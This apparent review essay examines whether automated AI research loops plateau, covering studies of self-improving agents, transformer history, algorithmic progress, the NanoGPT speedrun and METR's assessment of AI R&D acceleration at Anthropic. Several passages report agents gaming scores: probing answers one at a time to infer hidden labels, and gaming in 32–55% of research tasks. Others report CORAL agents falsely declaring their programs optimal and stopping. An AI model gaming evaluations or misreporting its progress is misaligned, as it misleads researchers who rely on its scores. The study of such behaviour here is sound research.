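InnovationEval is a demanding test, and so far it covers only one invention. The comparison also favors people, because Epoch AI chose a human method that had already worked. Other research groups were presumably trying to improve the same kind of training at the time, and many of their ideas probably failed. The test did not vary the budget, so it cannot show whether the agents had reached a limit or would have found a better method with ten times as much computing. Owen and Bye say that recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have.

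### Loops that did better than people

Anthropic's automated alignment researchers had much more success. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked them to find ways to train a strong model when only a weaker one is available to label the training examples. This AI safety problem is a small-scale version of people supervising AI that is more capable than they are.

The score is the "performance gap recovered", or

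(accuracy with weak labels − weak model's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − weak model's accuracy)

Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would be right 80% of the time after training on correct labels. If a method gets the strong model to 75% using only the weak model's labels, it has recovered three quarters of the gap, so it scores 0.75.

Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel and shared their findings. In five days, or 800 agent-hours, they reached 0.97 on a task that involved predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer. This cost about $18,000. Two of the study's researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached 0.23.

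The gap is too large to dismiss, but the comparison was uneven. The people tuned existing methods, whereas the agents could invent new ones and submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited submissions let the agents tune against the test. Some agents tried many random starting points and kept the best. Others changed one answer at a time and watched the score to work out the correct label. The researchers had not predicted these tricks, and limiting submissions stopped them only when the limit was about ten in hundreds of hours.

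Transfer to other problems is therefore a better test. Wen and colleagues applied two of the agents' methods to judging mathematics and computer code, changing only the settings. The best method worked on both. The other worked on mathematics but failed on code. It relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much less accurate on code. When they tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, performance rose by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect that the signal they drew from the larger model was too weak, and they tried only one way of drawing it.

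People also helped to keep the search going by giving each of the nine agents a different, loosely described research direction at the start. With these directions, the agents improved faster and reached higher final scores than when they all started without guidance and soon converged on a few approaches. The experiment provides little evidence about whether research loops level off, because a loop that scores 0.97 has almost no room to improve on a scale that ends at 1.

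AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's evolutionary search system, shows that a loop's discoveries can also produce useful savings at full scale, where costs are so large that small percentages matter. The company reported in 2025 that one of AlphaEvolve's scheduling rules recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. AlphaEvolve also sped up a piece of code used to train Gemini, Google's language model, which shortened the training by 1%.

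AlphaEvolve could measure something close to what Google wanted, such as running time or unused capacity, so a gain on the test was less likely to disappear in use. More generally, Chen and colleagues found in their survey that demonstrated self-improvement tends to be strongest where the verifier is strongest. But a list of AlphaEvolve's successes does not show whether its later gains took more attempts than its earlier ones.

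### Changing the search method

Several studies gave a stalled loop a new way to search. The fivefold improvement in *Bilevel Autoresearch* came largely from reducing the batch, the amount of text a model processes before each adjustment to its weights. On the processor Qu and Lu used, a smaller batch allowed more adjustments in the five minutes available. They found that the ordinary loop made the same two small improvements in all three runs and then kept proposing them again, with as many as 22 rejections in a row. The language model had tried a larger batch, which failed, but did not go on to try a smaller one.

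The new search procedures were supposed to break this habit, but another part of the experiment casts some doubt on whether they did. In one version of the system, the language model wrote new procedures that the software failed to apply properly. Two of its three runs still found the smaller batch, the change that had ended the plateau in the full system, and the average gain was about three quarters of the full system's. With three runs of each version, luck could account for much of the difference.

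Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Large Discovery Models*, tested the same kind of loop with far more attempts. With a language model alone, Karpathy's autoresearch levelled off at a loss of about 0.956 after 875 experiments. They added a statistical model that predicts how well each proposed change will score and how uncertain that prediction is. The loop uses both numbers to decide which proposals to run, so it sometimes tests an unfamiliar change that might score very well. This version reached a loss of 0.934.

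The loss fell, stopped falling, and fell again after the language model added new kinds of changes to the search. When the model could not add them, the loop levelled off at a higher loss. The loop also did worse when it always ran the proposal with the highest predicted score. It did better when it considered 64 candidates before each experiment instead of 16, even with the same number of training runs.

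Some of the difference between 0.956 and 0.934 may be due to hardware, because Yu and colleagues also ran their method on a newer chip, which can do more training in five minutes. On the same type of chip, the new method lowered the loss about 2.4 times as much as the language model alone. They conclude that the original loop could write useful changes but was poor at choosing which ones to test. Skeptics would call this a lack of research taste, and a fairly standard statistical method made up for some of it.

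### When more budget stops helping

A loop can also stop improving because its agents stop working. In *Stateless Language Agents*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2026) gave an existing system called CORAL a billion tokens to speed up a program for graphics processors. The last improvement came after 231 million tokens, and the rest of the budget produced none. The agents repeatedly declared their programs optimal, and in 98% of the final 1,500 sessions they used no tools. Restarting them did not help because each agent resumed the conversation in which it had decided to stop.

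Zhang and colleagues address this by giving the agents no lasting memory of their own. Ordinary software stores the programs and test results, and for each step it starts a new agent with only the information required for that step. An advisor agent sees a summary of all the results and assigns experiments, and each of the other agents works on one assignment.

They compared this system with three others on a public programming test from Anthropic, where the aim is to make a small program finish in fewer processor cycles. Every system used GPT-5.5 and ran three times with a billion tokens. The new system averaged 1,112 cycles, and its worst run beat the best of the nine rival runs. It matched the strongest rival's average final result with 93% fewer tokens. But its returns were already falling, as quadrupling the budget from 250 million tokens to a billion reduced the cycle count by only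 about 3%.

The results on four larger software projects differed from these. The table shows scores out of 100 for the new system and its strongest rival on each project.

| Project | New system, 175 million tokens | New system, 700 million | Strongest rival, 175 million | Strongest rival, 700 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting an XML library in assembly language | 18.8 | 31.3 | 19.7 | 24.6 |
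| Rewriting Git in the language Zig | 20.4 | 28.8 | 24.3 | 28.0 |
| Rewriting Dart in the language Haskell | 15.4 | 45.3 | 26.7 | 38.6 |
| Building a compiler for the language Lua | 80.2 | 96.2 | 83.0 | 90.7 |

The new system trailed on all four projects after a quarter of the budget was spent but led on all four at the end. A short test would have favored the wrong system. It could also have made a slow start look like a plateau, as on the Dart project, where the score nearly tripled. Each result comes from a single run, so the exact margins are unreliable, but the late gains are less likely to be a fluke because they appeared on all four projects. None of the tasks involved training a model.

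The information agents can see appears to matter more as a run gets longer. When Zhang and colleagues let the agents read one another's work and the full history, the result on the programming test was 224 cycles worse after a billion tokens. The same change made the result only 5 to 11 cycles worse over shorter continuations of 100 million tokens. The longer comparison includes just one run of the altered system, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

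### A simple loop against complicated ones

*Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) helps check whether a good loop needs a complex design, as these studies might suggest, by comparing seven search methods under the same conditions. It adapted Karpathy's small training program and set nine goals, such as using fewer parameters, less training data or less memory. A program counted only if its held-out loss stayed below a fixed threshold. Each search could run up to 100 experiments of about ten minutes each.

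Six of the methods used a language model, either Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra. The simplest, which worked much like autoresearch, came second overall with both models, ahead of several systems that coordinate teams of agents or maintain populations of programs. The system that came first with Opus 5 came fifth out of six with GPT-6 Astra. It ran an average of 85 experiments with Opus 5 but only 30 with GPT-6 Astra. So a search method that suits one model may not suit another.

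The plain loop's good results do not necessarily contradict the earlier studies. Qu and Lu used a DeepSeek chat model, while the Arena used two of the strongest models of 2026 and gave the plain loop the full record of its past experiments, including failures. A stronger model may need less outside help to avoid repeating itself. A hundred experiments may also be too few for a method's advantages to appear, given how late Zhang's system took the lead.

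The weakest method, the only one without a language model, tuned a fixed list of settings and stopped improving early in the search for a smaller network. The better methods often kept improving until near the end, so in most cases 100 experiments had not exhausted the possible gains. With Opus 5, the best programs needed 13.2 million parameters instead of 50.3 million, and less than 1% of the original training memory.

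Some of the gains faded in longer training. One program reached a given loss with far fewer tokens. When Chen, Ge and colleagues trained it for an hour, it stayed ahead of the original for about 51 minutes, five times the length of the runs used to find it, but finished with a loss of 0.948 against the original's 0.930. Its training schedule had lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, almost to zero after 27 minutes, so it could improve little in the remaining time.

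The ideas held up better than the finished programs. A new search, optimized for an hour of training, could choose and modify discoveries from all the earlier searches. It found a program with a loss of 0.911 and the same number of parameters as the original. This supports searching with small experiments and then adapting the results, as long as the loop has enough compute for some longer runs. Training a leading model still takes far more compute than an hour on one processor.

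### What a stronger model adds

In Si's experiments, Opus continued to improve where two other models had stopped. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives another example, from a contest to train an image classifier as quickly as possible. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could add nothing new to the leading program, Hiverge, so they started from an older one. Most of their gains came from shortening the training schedule, and every run of both models settled on nearly the same length. Claude Fable added new ideas to the leading program. The post measured each solution over 200 runs, which makes a lucky result unlikely.

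This is to be expected if a plateau reflects how likely a particular model is to propose something useful. A stronger model is more likely to do so, and the loop can start improving again. But a stronger model does not guarantee success, as the later InnovationEval runs showed. And if the loop's own discoveries do not help produce that model, the loop depends on progress from outside.

### Improving the research agent

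The most direct way for a research loop to improve itself is to work on the agent that runs the research. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, changing the agent's harness but not the language models. One agent, running Claude Opus 4.7, proposed a rewrite of the code of a second agent, running Gemini 3 Flash. The rewritten agent then worked through a set of research and programming tasks on a fixed budget. The loop kept the rewrite only if the agent's solutions scored higher on data it could not see.

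In eight days, the loop tried 99 rewrites and kept seven, which raised the agent's score from 0.703 to 0.778. The last improvement came on the 85th attempt. Weco AI, which ran the study, had spent two years developing its own agent by hand, and that agent scored 0.749. Two further runs of the loop kept only two and four rewrites, so the main run's steady progress may be partly luck.

Several of the changes addressed problems that had stalled other loops. The original agent always built on its highest-scoring program. The final agent divided its attempts among five strategies, and every five steps it continued the best program so far under a different strategy. It also read a short summary of past attempts instead of the whole history, which made its prompts up to about 50 times shorter. Zhang and colleagues had developed a similar remedy by hand.

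The gains carried over to four benchmarks that the loop had not used, including one on weather forecasting. On all four, the final agent matched or beat Weco's hand-built one. On a separate set of tasks, it gamed the score in 32% of cases, compared with 55% for the original agent. A loop that selects for high scores could easily have made gaming more common. Hiding the final test from the agent may have helped, though the study did not identify which rewrites reduced the gaming.

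For self-improvement to speed up, the improved agent must also be better at improving agents. Srikanth and colleagues tested this by putting an agent from the middle of the main run in charge of the rewriting. In three runs of 50 steps, it brought the grade to an average of 0.780, while Weco's hand-built agent reached 0.782 from the same starting point. The improved agent got close to its final level after about 20 steps rather than 40, but the results varied too much between runs to show that it was faster.

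All these runs ended near the same grade. The main run finished at 0.778, and the two groups of later runs averaged 0.780 and 0.782, with little progress towards the end. This could mean that there is a limit to how much changes to the harness can improve Gemini 3 Flash's performance on these tasks. The evidence is weak because the later runs were short and all began from an agent that the main run had produced.

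### Plateaus without a demonstrated wall

The clearest plateaus depended on the model or the search method, so none was a limit on automated research in general. CORAL stopped with most of its tokens unused, but another system using the same model did better on the same task. Karpathy's original loop levelled off over 875 experiments, but Yu's version reached lower losses. In Si's speed task, two models stopped early while a third continued.

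A larger budget did not help CORAL once its agents had stopped trying, but it slightly improved the results of Zhang's system on the programming test and greatly improved them on the Dart project. A graphics-processor task was the only one in the study by Zhang and colleagues on which none of the four systems improved much over the last three quarters of the budget. They suggest that the agents' choice of programming language may be the reason, because all the best solutions used a language that gives limited control over the chip. Nobody has shown how much better a solution to this task could be.

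InnovationEval comes closest to showing a hard wall, because no agent matched a method people had already found, even with access to the paper. But a hard wall would have to persist as compute grew by several orders of magnitude, and Epoch AI tested each agent at about 3,000 processor-hours. People also had a much better solution to the speed task, but Si and colleagues stopped after ten rounds, while their best model was still improving.

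The experiments show neither a hard wall nor a loop that can keep improving indefinitely. The longest ran for days on small models or single programs, using language models that the loop did not retrain. When researchers restarted a stalled loop, they usually supplied the new model or search method themselves. Srikanth's loop found improvements to its search method on its own, but the experiment did not show that they made later improvements come faster.

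## Whether past AI progress came in steps small enough to search for

No automated research loop has run long enough to show whether years of searching would produce an advance as large as the transformer. Search can reach such an advance with a reasonable amount of compute only if the advance divides into parts that each raise a score. The history of AI offers an indirect test, since we can check whether past large advances divided this way.

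Older evidence from computing suggests that progress came in small steps. In 2013 Katja Grace compared several decades of progress in algorithms and hardware, in areas such as chess, Go and physics simulation. According to *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Grace found that better algorithms had contributed roughly 50% to 100% as much as better hardware, mostly through incremental improvements that produced fairly smooth curves. Grace warned that the estimates were probably optimistic, partly because progress tends to be faster on problems that have good measures. The estimates also don't show how much of AI research resembles the fields she studied, where progress can be scored.

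### The parts of the transformer

Before 2017, most neural networks for language were recurrent, and the most common type was the LSTM (long short-term memory). A recurrent network processes a sentence one word at a time and carries a running summary forward. The summary loses detail in long sentences, and the network can't process the tenth word until it has finished the ninth. Attention reduces the loss of detail by letting the network use all the words of the input and give each one a weight. The transformer kept attention and dropped recurrence, so during training it can process all the words of a text at once.

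Patel's claim that researchers could have invented the transformer two years earlier comes from the AI researcher Sholto Douglas. Many researchers had already identified attention as a way to carry information across long sequences and to train in parallel. Most of the other parts also existed and had improved results somewhere.

| Part | Year | Earlier evidence that it helped |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 2014 | Better translation by recurrent networks |
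| Residual connections, which let information skip layers | 2015 | Better image recognition |
| Layer normalization, which keeps a network's internal values in a stable range | 2016 | Faster training of recurrent networks |
| Attention without recurrence | 2016 | Record results at judging whether one sentence follows from another |
| Several attention calculations side by side | 2017 | None before the transformer, but using only one made its translations worse |

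The new step was to build a whole translation system from attention without recurrence. Attention alone cannot distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog", so the system needed an added signal for each word's position. The original design also trained poorly unless the learning rate started low and rose gradually. An agent that only removed recurrence would probably have lowered the translation score.

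Attention produced a large gain in the 2014 experiments on translating English into French. It raised a recurrent network's score from 17.8 to 26.8 on BLEU, a 100-point scale that measures overlap with human translations. However, an older system that translated phrase by phrase scored 33.3, and neural systems did not clearly overtake that method until 2016. An automated research loop would have rejected attention if it compared every proposal with the best translation system of any kind, but not if it compared proposals only with other neural networks.

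The dates also make a gap of about one year easier to defend than the claimed two. In mid-2015, neither residual connections nor layer normalization had appeared. Researchers had substitutes, such as an earlier kind of skip connection, so a transformer may have been possible then, but its inventors would have had to solve more problems than the 2017 inventors did.

### Whether the path is visible only afterwards

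A step-by-step explanation can make an invention look easier than it was. *You Could've Invented Transformers* observes that ordinary tutorials make the transformer's design look as if it had "dropped out of the sky", and proposes one that would build up to it gradually from the simplest language models. Such a tutorial could show that a path to the transformer exists, but an automated research loop would have to search for that path without the writer's knowledge of the final design.

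In 2016 Chris Olah, whom Patel also cites, co-wrote a survey of four promising ways to extend recurrent networks. One was attention. The others gave a network an external memory, let it vary how much it computed per step, or let it call small programs. All four had encouraging results, and the survey treated attention as an addition to recurrent networks rather than a replacement. An automated research loop running then would have had good reasons to spend most of its attempts on other ideas.

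The people involved disagree about how much luck it took. The Financial Times article *Transformers: the Google scientists who pioneered an AI revolution* describes as serendipity an early 2017 conversation in a Google hallway, where Ashish Vaswani and Jakob Uszkoreit discussed a new idea for translation. Uszkoreit told an interviewer in 2024 that his team had been pushing attention models for years before the paper, and that people like to tell the story as if one paper had started everything. Dzmitry Bahdanau, who led the 2014 work on attention, wrote in an email quoted in *Pandemonium* that others would soon have found attention without him. His view supports Patel on attention but has little bearing on the later decision to drop recurrence.

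An idea can be available for years without spreading. Turing Post's *Who came up with the term "attention"?* discusses a 1991 design that the researcher Sebastian Raschka considers fundamentally similar to modern transformers. The design had little influence on language systems for more than two decades, probably because computers were too slow and data too scarce to show its value. But researchers quickly saw the value of the 2017 version. One recalls seeing the paper and telling labmates that recurrent networks were dead.

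The transformer was hard to propose but easy to score. Search suits such problems, provided that a model's chance of proposing the right combination of parts is not extremely small. Many capable researchers had the parts and an automatic way to score translations for about a year without putting the parts together. Patel would take this as evidence that persistent agents could find advances that people overlook. A skeptic could reply that having the score did not lead anyone to the transformer during that year.

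### Where a 22,000-fold gain came from

An earlier study estimated that algorithmic progress made training language models about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tries to identify which changes produced that improvement, and measures each by its compute-equivalent gain. If a new method needs one-fifth of the computing to reach the same loss as an old one, its gain is five.

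They began with a small modern transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more computing the model needed to reach a fixed loss on held-out data. The components included the optimizer, the way of encoding word positions, and the activation function (the simple formula that each artificial neuron applies to its input). Most replacements multiplied the computing needed by less than 1.5, and no single replacement within the transformer family multiplied it by much more than two.

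An automated search that scored each candidate could have found one widely used activation function, because the discovery needed little theory. Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, tried several variants in 2020, found that some scored better, and jokingly attributed their success to "divine benevolence".

Small gains also overlap. Multiplying the separate results, including the move from an LSTM, predicted a total gain of 21.7, but the combined changes gave 7.9. A loop that combines the gains from separate tests could therefore greatly overestimate the total, unless it retests each change on top of the others, as autoresearch does.

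Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computing used. A modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM at a loss that small models reach easily, and 29 times as efficient at a lower loss. At 2017 computing budgets, they estimated that it was about 77 times as efficient. They extended the curves to 2023 budgets and combined them with estimates for other changes, which gave a total efficiency gain of about 3,360 times.

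| Change | Gain at 2023 budgets | Share of the total, counted in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7 times | 16% |
| All the smaller changes together | 2.6 times | 12% |

The shares count doublings because the gains multiply. The transformer accounts for about 8.5 of the 11.7 doublings.

These figures are uncertain. The largest network in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, so the 2023 figures rest on a long extrapolation, and a small error in the slope of the LSTM's curve would change them greatly. Researchers have also put far less work into tuning large LSTMs than large transformers, which may exaggerate the difference. The study did not test changes to training data, and it covers only the period before reasoning models. Its total also falls short of the 22,000 it was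 meant to explain by a factor of about 6.5. Better data, errors in the extrapolation or many small changes could each account for part of that gap.

### Large gains from modest ideas

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that future progress may depend more on new architectures than on refinements, which would limit a loop that only refines. But the size of a gain is a poor guide to how hard the idea was to find. A loop could have kept the transformer without measuring a 352-fold improvement, because the transformer beat an LSTM even at sizes small enough for the loop to test. Most of the transformer's eventual value came from people training larger models with the same idea.

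The second large change was closer to tuning. With a fixed computing budget, a laboratory can train a big model on less text or a smaller one on more. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended putting most of any extra computing into bigger models. In 2022, a DeepMind team trained more than 400 models and found that model size and training data should grow at the same rate. A loop could run this kind of survey, since it involves varying two numbers and measuring the loss. But the two rules perform about equally well within the range OpenAI had tested and differ noticeably only in larger runs, so a loop limited to small experiments would have had no reason to change the rule.

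Dependence on scale also limits what a faster research loop could gain without more chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only with enough training compute to use them. In that case, a laboratory that automated its research would get a burst of better algorithms but could not benefit fully from them until it bought more hardware.

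Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the point but expects the effect to be small. He guesses that AI companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months. Computing budgets grow relatively little in that time, so scale would account for little of the measured progress. The 22,000-fold estimate, by contrast, compares methods across more than a decade of budget growth. Davidson asks companies to publish the data that would test his guess.

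Whether efficiency appears to improve can depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large transformers that all use the mixture-of-experts design. The models' efficiency gain over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but their gain over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of two. A long exponential trend in efficiency therefore need not mean that researchers kept finding new ideas.

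### Data and model design since 2019

The study that Patel cited against Wu starts after the transformer's invention, so it shows what kind of progress followed. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared public work from 2019 to 2025, a period one year shorter than Patel later said. For each year, they took one published recipe for building and training a model and one public collection of text. They trained models with different combinations of recipe and text, then tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. They could not use held-out loss because a model tends to predict text better when the text resembles its training data.

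At the largest budget, 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, newer data gave a 12.0-fold gain and newer model recipes a 3.7-fold gain. Counted in doublings, data accounts for about two thirds of the total. The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, since adding their separate effects explained 88% of the variation in scores. An automated research loop could therefore work on one without first getting the other right.

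The 2019 data consisted of about nine billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. Later collections drew on the whole web and used trained classifiers to predict which pages would improve a model. Patel also credits synthetic text, but the study did not examine whether synthetic text can expand a collection without making models worse, so its results support only the case for better filtering.

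Larger models may gain less from filtering. Patel and Han's biggest runs used about a thousandth of the computing that Gundlach and colleagues assume for a notable model of 2023. A small model has little capacity to waste on bad text, but a large one may do better with more text, even if its average quality is lower. A laboratory that filters too strictly also has to repeat the remaining text dozens of times, which makes the model worse. Gundlach and colleagues judged from earlier work at larger scales that most historical web collections were within a factor of three of one another, well below Patel and Han's factor of 12. Different collections and tests could also explain the gap.

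The comparison probably undervalues model design as well. Patel and Han note that much design research aimed to make large training runs possible at all, by preventing failures and reducing memory use. A change that lets a laboratory use a hundred times as many chips may save nothing in a small run, so it would count for almost nothing in their results.

### The NanoGPT speed record

The most detailed public history of small steps comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, which Si's loop also attempted. Entrants compete to train a small language model to a fixed loss in the least time. The contest's code repository, *modded-nanogpt*, lists the records and the changes behind them.

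From May 2024 to mid-January 2025, 19 successive improvements cut the time from 45 minutes to just under three, a 15-fold speedup. Each cut the time by about 13% on average. The largest single cut was 32%, from 22.3 minutes to 15.2, and came from a package of four changes, including a different activation function. Measured in doublings, it contributed about a seventh of the total speedup. Two other records each cut the time by about 30%, one by tuning the learning rate and encoding word positions differently, the other by handling attention over long texts more efficiently. Muon, a new optimizer that was later used well beyond the contest, saved 21% when it first appeared.

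The record then stayed near three minutes until July 2025. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes how it then fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds, through changes often unpublished elsewhere. By May 2026, it took three Yale students dozens of failed experiments to cut the record by 0.6 seconds, to 81.2 seconds, as they recount in *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026). In June, an AI system lowered it from 79.7 seconds to 77.34, according to a post by Yiping Wang on Backlist (2026).

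That makes training about 35 times as fast as at the start. The first 15-fold gain took under eight months, and the next 17 months made it another 2.3 times as fast. People kept finding small improvements, but each took more effort, as those who expect falling returns would predict. The pause in early 2025 looks like a plateau that ended without any change in how the contest was scored, though a lull in interest could have produced the same pattern.

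AI agents had needed a lot of help with this kind of work. Prime Intellect ran two of them on a version of the contest that counts training steps, and its staff intervened about 100 times. Mostly they only checked on progress, but in an important early intervention they told the agents to keep improving on each new record instead of stopping once they beat the original target of 3,500 steps. People later beat the agents' best result.

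Many of the speedrun contest's discoveries proved useful outside it. By January 2026, Karpathy could spend about $73 to train a model that outscored the original GPT-2, which cost roughly $43,000 to train in 2019. Many of the recent improvements came from the speedrun, though cheaper and faster chips account for part of the saving.

The contest is still a biased sample of research. It accepts only changes that improve the time, so an idea that needed two further inventions before it helped would never appear in the history. Every entrant also started from a transformer, so the record shows only how much small steps can improve a design that somebody has already found.

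Small steps can also look like a leap when a company releases them together. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined OpenAI's figures for 13 models and found that loss on a fixed set of the company's code had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than before. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) proposes a default explanation, though not an established one, that the sudden drop combines many separate improvements with a large increase in computing. OpenAI had struggled to scale up training for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March as two years of research coming to fruition at once.

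### How much a loop could have found

Gundlach's breakdown suggests that an automated research loop that could find only the smaller changes would have produced roughly 12% of the gain up to 2023, measured in doublings. Adding the balance between model size and training data raises this to roughly 28%, provided the loop could do training runs large enough to reveal the difference. If the unexplained factor of 6.5 also came from small changes, the share rises to about 41%. The rest depends on whether a loop could have found the transformer.

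Progress after 2019 was much better suited to search. Better filtering, new optimizers and most of the speedrun's changes were separate improvements that an experiment could measure. The main exceptions in these studies are the advances that made large training runs possible, because a small test would have shown little benefit from them.

The intermediate steps toward the transformer produced measurable results, but on different tasks, and attention at first trailed the best translation system. To follow that path, an automated research loop would have needed to test ideas on several tasks, combine results from separate fields and keep a promising method that was still losing to an older one. Language models are good at combining results from separate fields, and evolutionary search can help keep promising methods that aren't yet the best. A loop that started from an LSTM in 2014, with one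 score and a rule that kept only improvements, would more likely have produced a well-tuned LSTM than a transformer.

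## Whether AI is speeding up AI research at the laboratories

The leading laboratories now use AI throughout their research, so a nearby wall or a steep fall in returns should show up in their records. Their progress would slow, or keep its pace only because they added chips and staff faster than before. The most detailed study of such records so far found the opposite at Anthropic, although outsiders cannot see most of the evidence.

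### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

On November 5 METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. They saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models.

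METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the pace were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the team was not unanimous.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

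The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other analyses of the data, such as those that assume a different distribution of task difficulty, give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of them fit about equally well. A value of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

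### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current speedup, but that other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. Taken literally, the guess means that without AI's help Anthropic would now be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before, rather than twice as fast.

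Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that AI had let them try far more ideas. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. The first account is close to the argument for search, because quicker attempts let researchers make more of them, but people were still choosing what to try.

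METR also reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement. This is consistent with InnovationEval, in which agents working alone failed to match a single published method. Researchers at Anthropic did describe "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions might come soon. The doubling is therefore much better evidence of how much AI can help a staff of experts than of what a closed loop could do.

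### Bottlenecks and redactions

METR's finding on bottlenecks bears most directly on whether a wall is close. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, summarizes it as no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that METR saw no strong diminishing returns either. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement.)

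Outsiders can't check this finding because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, including details of bottlenecks and forecasts and METR's estimates of algorithmic progress. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

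### How much faster the researchers must be

If AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much more in three steps.

1. A model's capability depends on both training compute and the efficiency of the software. Suppose each used to supply half of the progress. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total. If software used to supply two thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three, to allow for doubt about the speedup and AI's share of it.
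2. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labor and compute matter equally, and neither easily replaces the other, the pace of software progress rises with the square root of labor. Doubling or tripling that pace then takes four to nine times as much labor.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months at the higher pace, researchers need still more help just to maintain it. Cotra's final figure is about tenfold.

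Tenfold here means researchers do everything ten times as fast, including thinking and reading, which helps more than having ten times as many researchers. The tenfold figure is four times the 2.5 that Kwa estimated in July from how much code Anthropic was producing. Some of the gap may be real, since Anthropic had newer models by October and Kwa counted only help with coding. The rest shows how much such estimates depend on their assumptions. If the true overall speedup were 1.3 and software supplied half of earlier progress, the first two steps would give a labor speedup of only about 2.6.

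Cotra points out that Anthropic's staff reported a similar gain. In informal Slack polls, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. The agreement is weak support, because people voted with emoji reactions and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. METR (2026) had already criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and the way it framed questions, and noted that it is hard to get accurate answers from such surveys.

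A tenfold speedup would also be hard to reconcile with the argument that research taste holds AI back. If judgement still happened at the old human speed, it could have made up no more than 10% of the original work, even if AI did everything else instantly. The skeptics estimated that ten times as much engineering would at most double the pace, which implies that judgement made up about 44% of the work. Either judgement takes up less of the work than they thought, or AI has begun to speed up judgement too, or the tenfold estimate is too high.

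### OpenAI's records of individual tasks

OpenAI has measured how often its agents complete the tasks that researchers give them. In October, agents working without help completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March (OpenAI, *Research acceleration*, November 2026). The results varied by type of work, with agents succeeding at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026).

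An agent with a 46% success rate is very useful to a researcher who can check and fix its work, but much less useful on its own. Suppose a small project consists of five such tasks, each of which must succeed on the first try. The chance that an agent completes the project alone is 0.46⁵, or about 2%. At March's success rate, it would have been 0.06%. Agents that correct their own mistakes would do better, so the example exaggerates the difficulty. But it shows how AI can save researchers a lot of time and still seldom finish a project by itself.

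According to OpenAI's September report of the same name, the company at that point used an AI classifier to estimate how long each task would take a person and whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which probably removed much of the open-ended work. People stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

By mid-August, according to the same report, agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labor in the research organization. They were doing more of every kind of research work than in January, but high-level planning still made up a minimal fraction of their output. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, though OpenAI notes that its compute supply had also grown.

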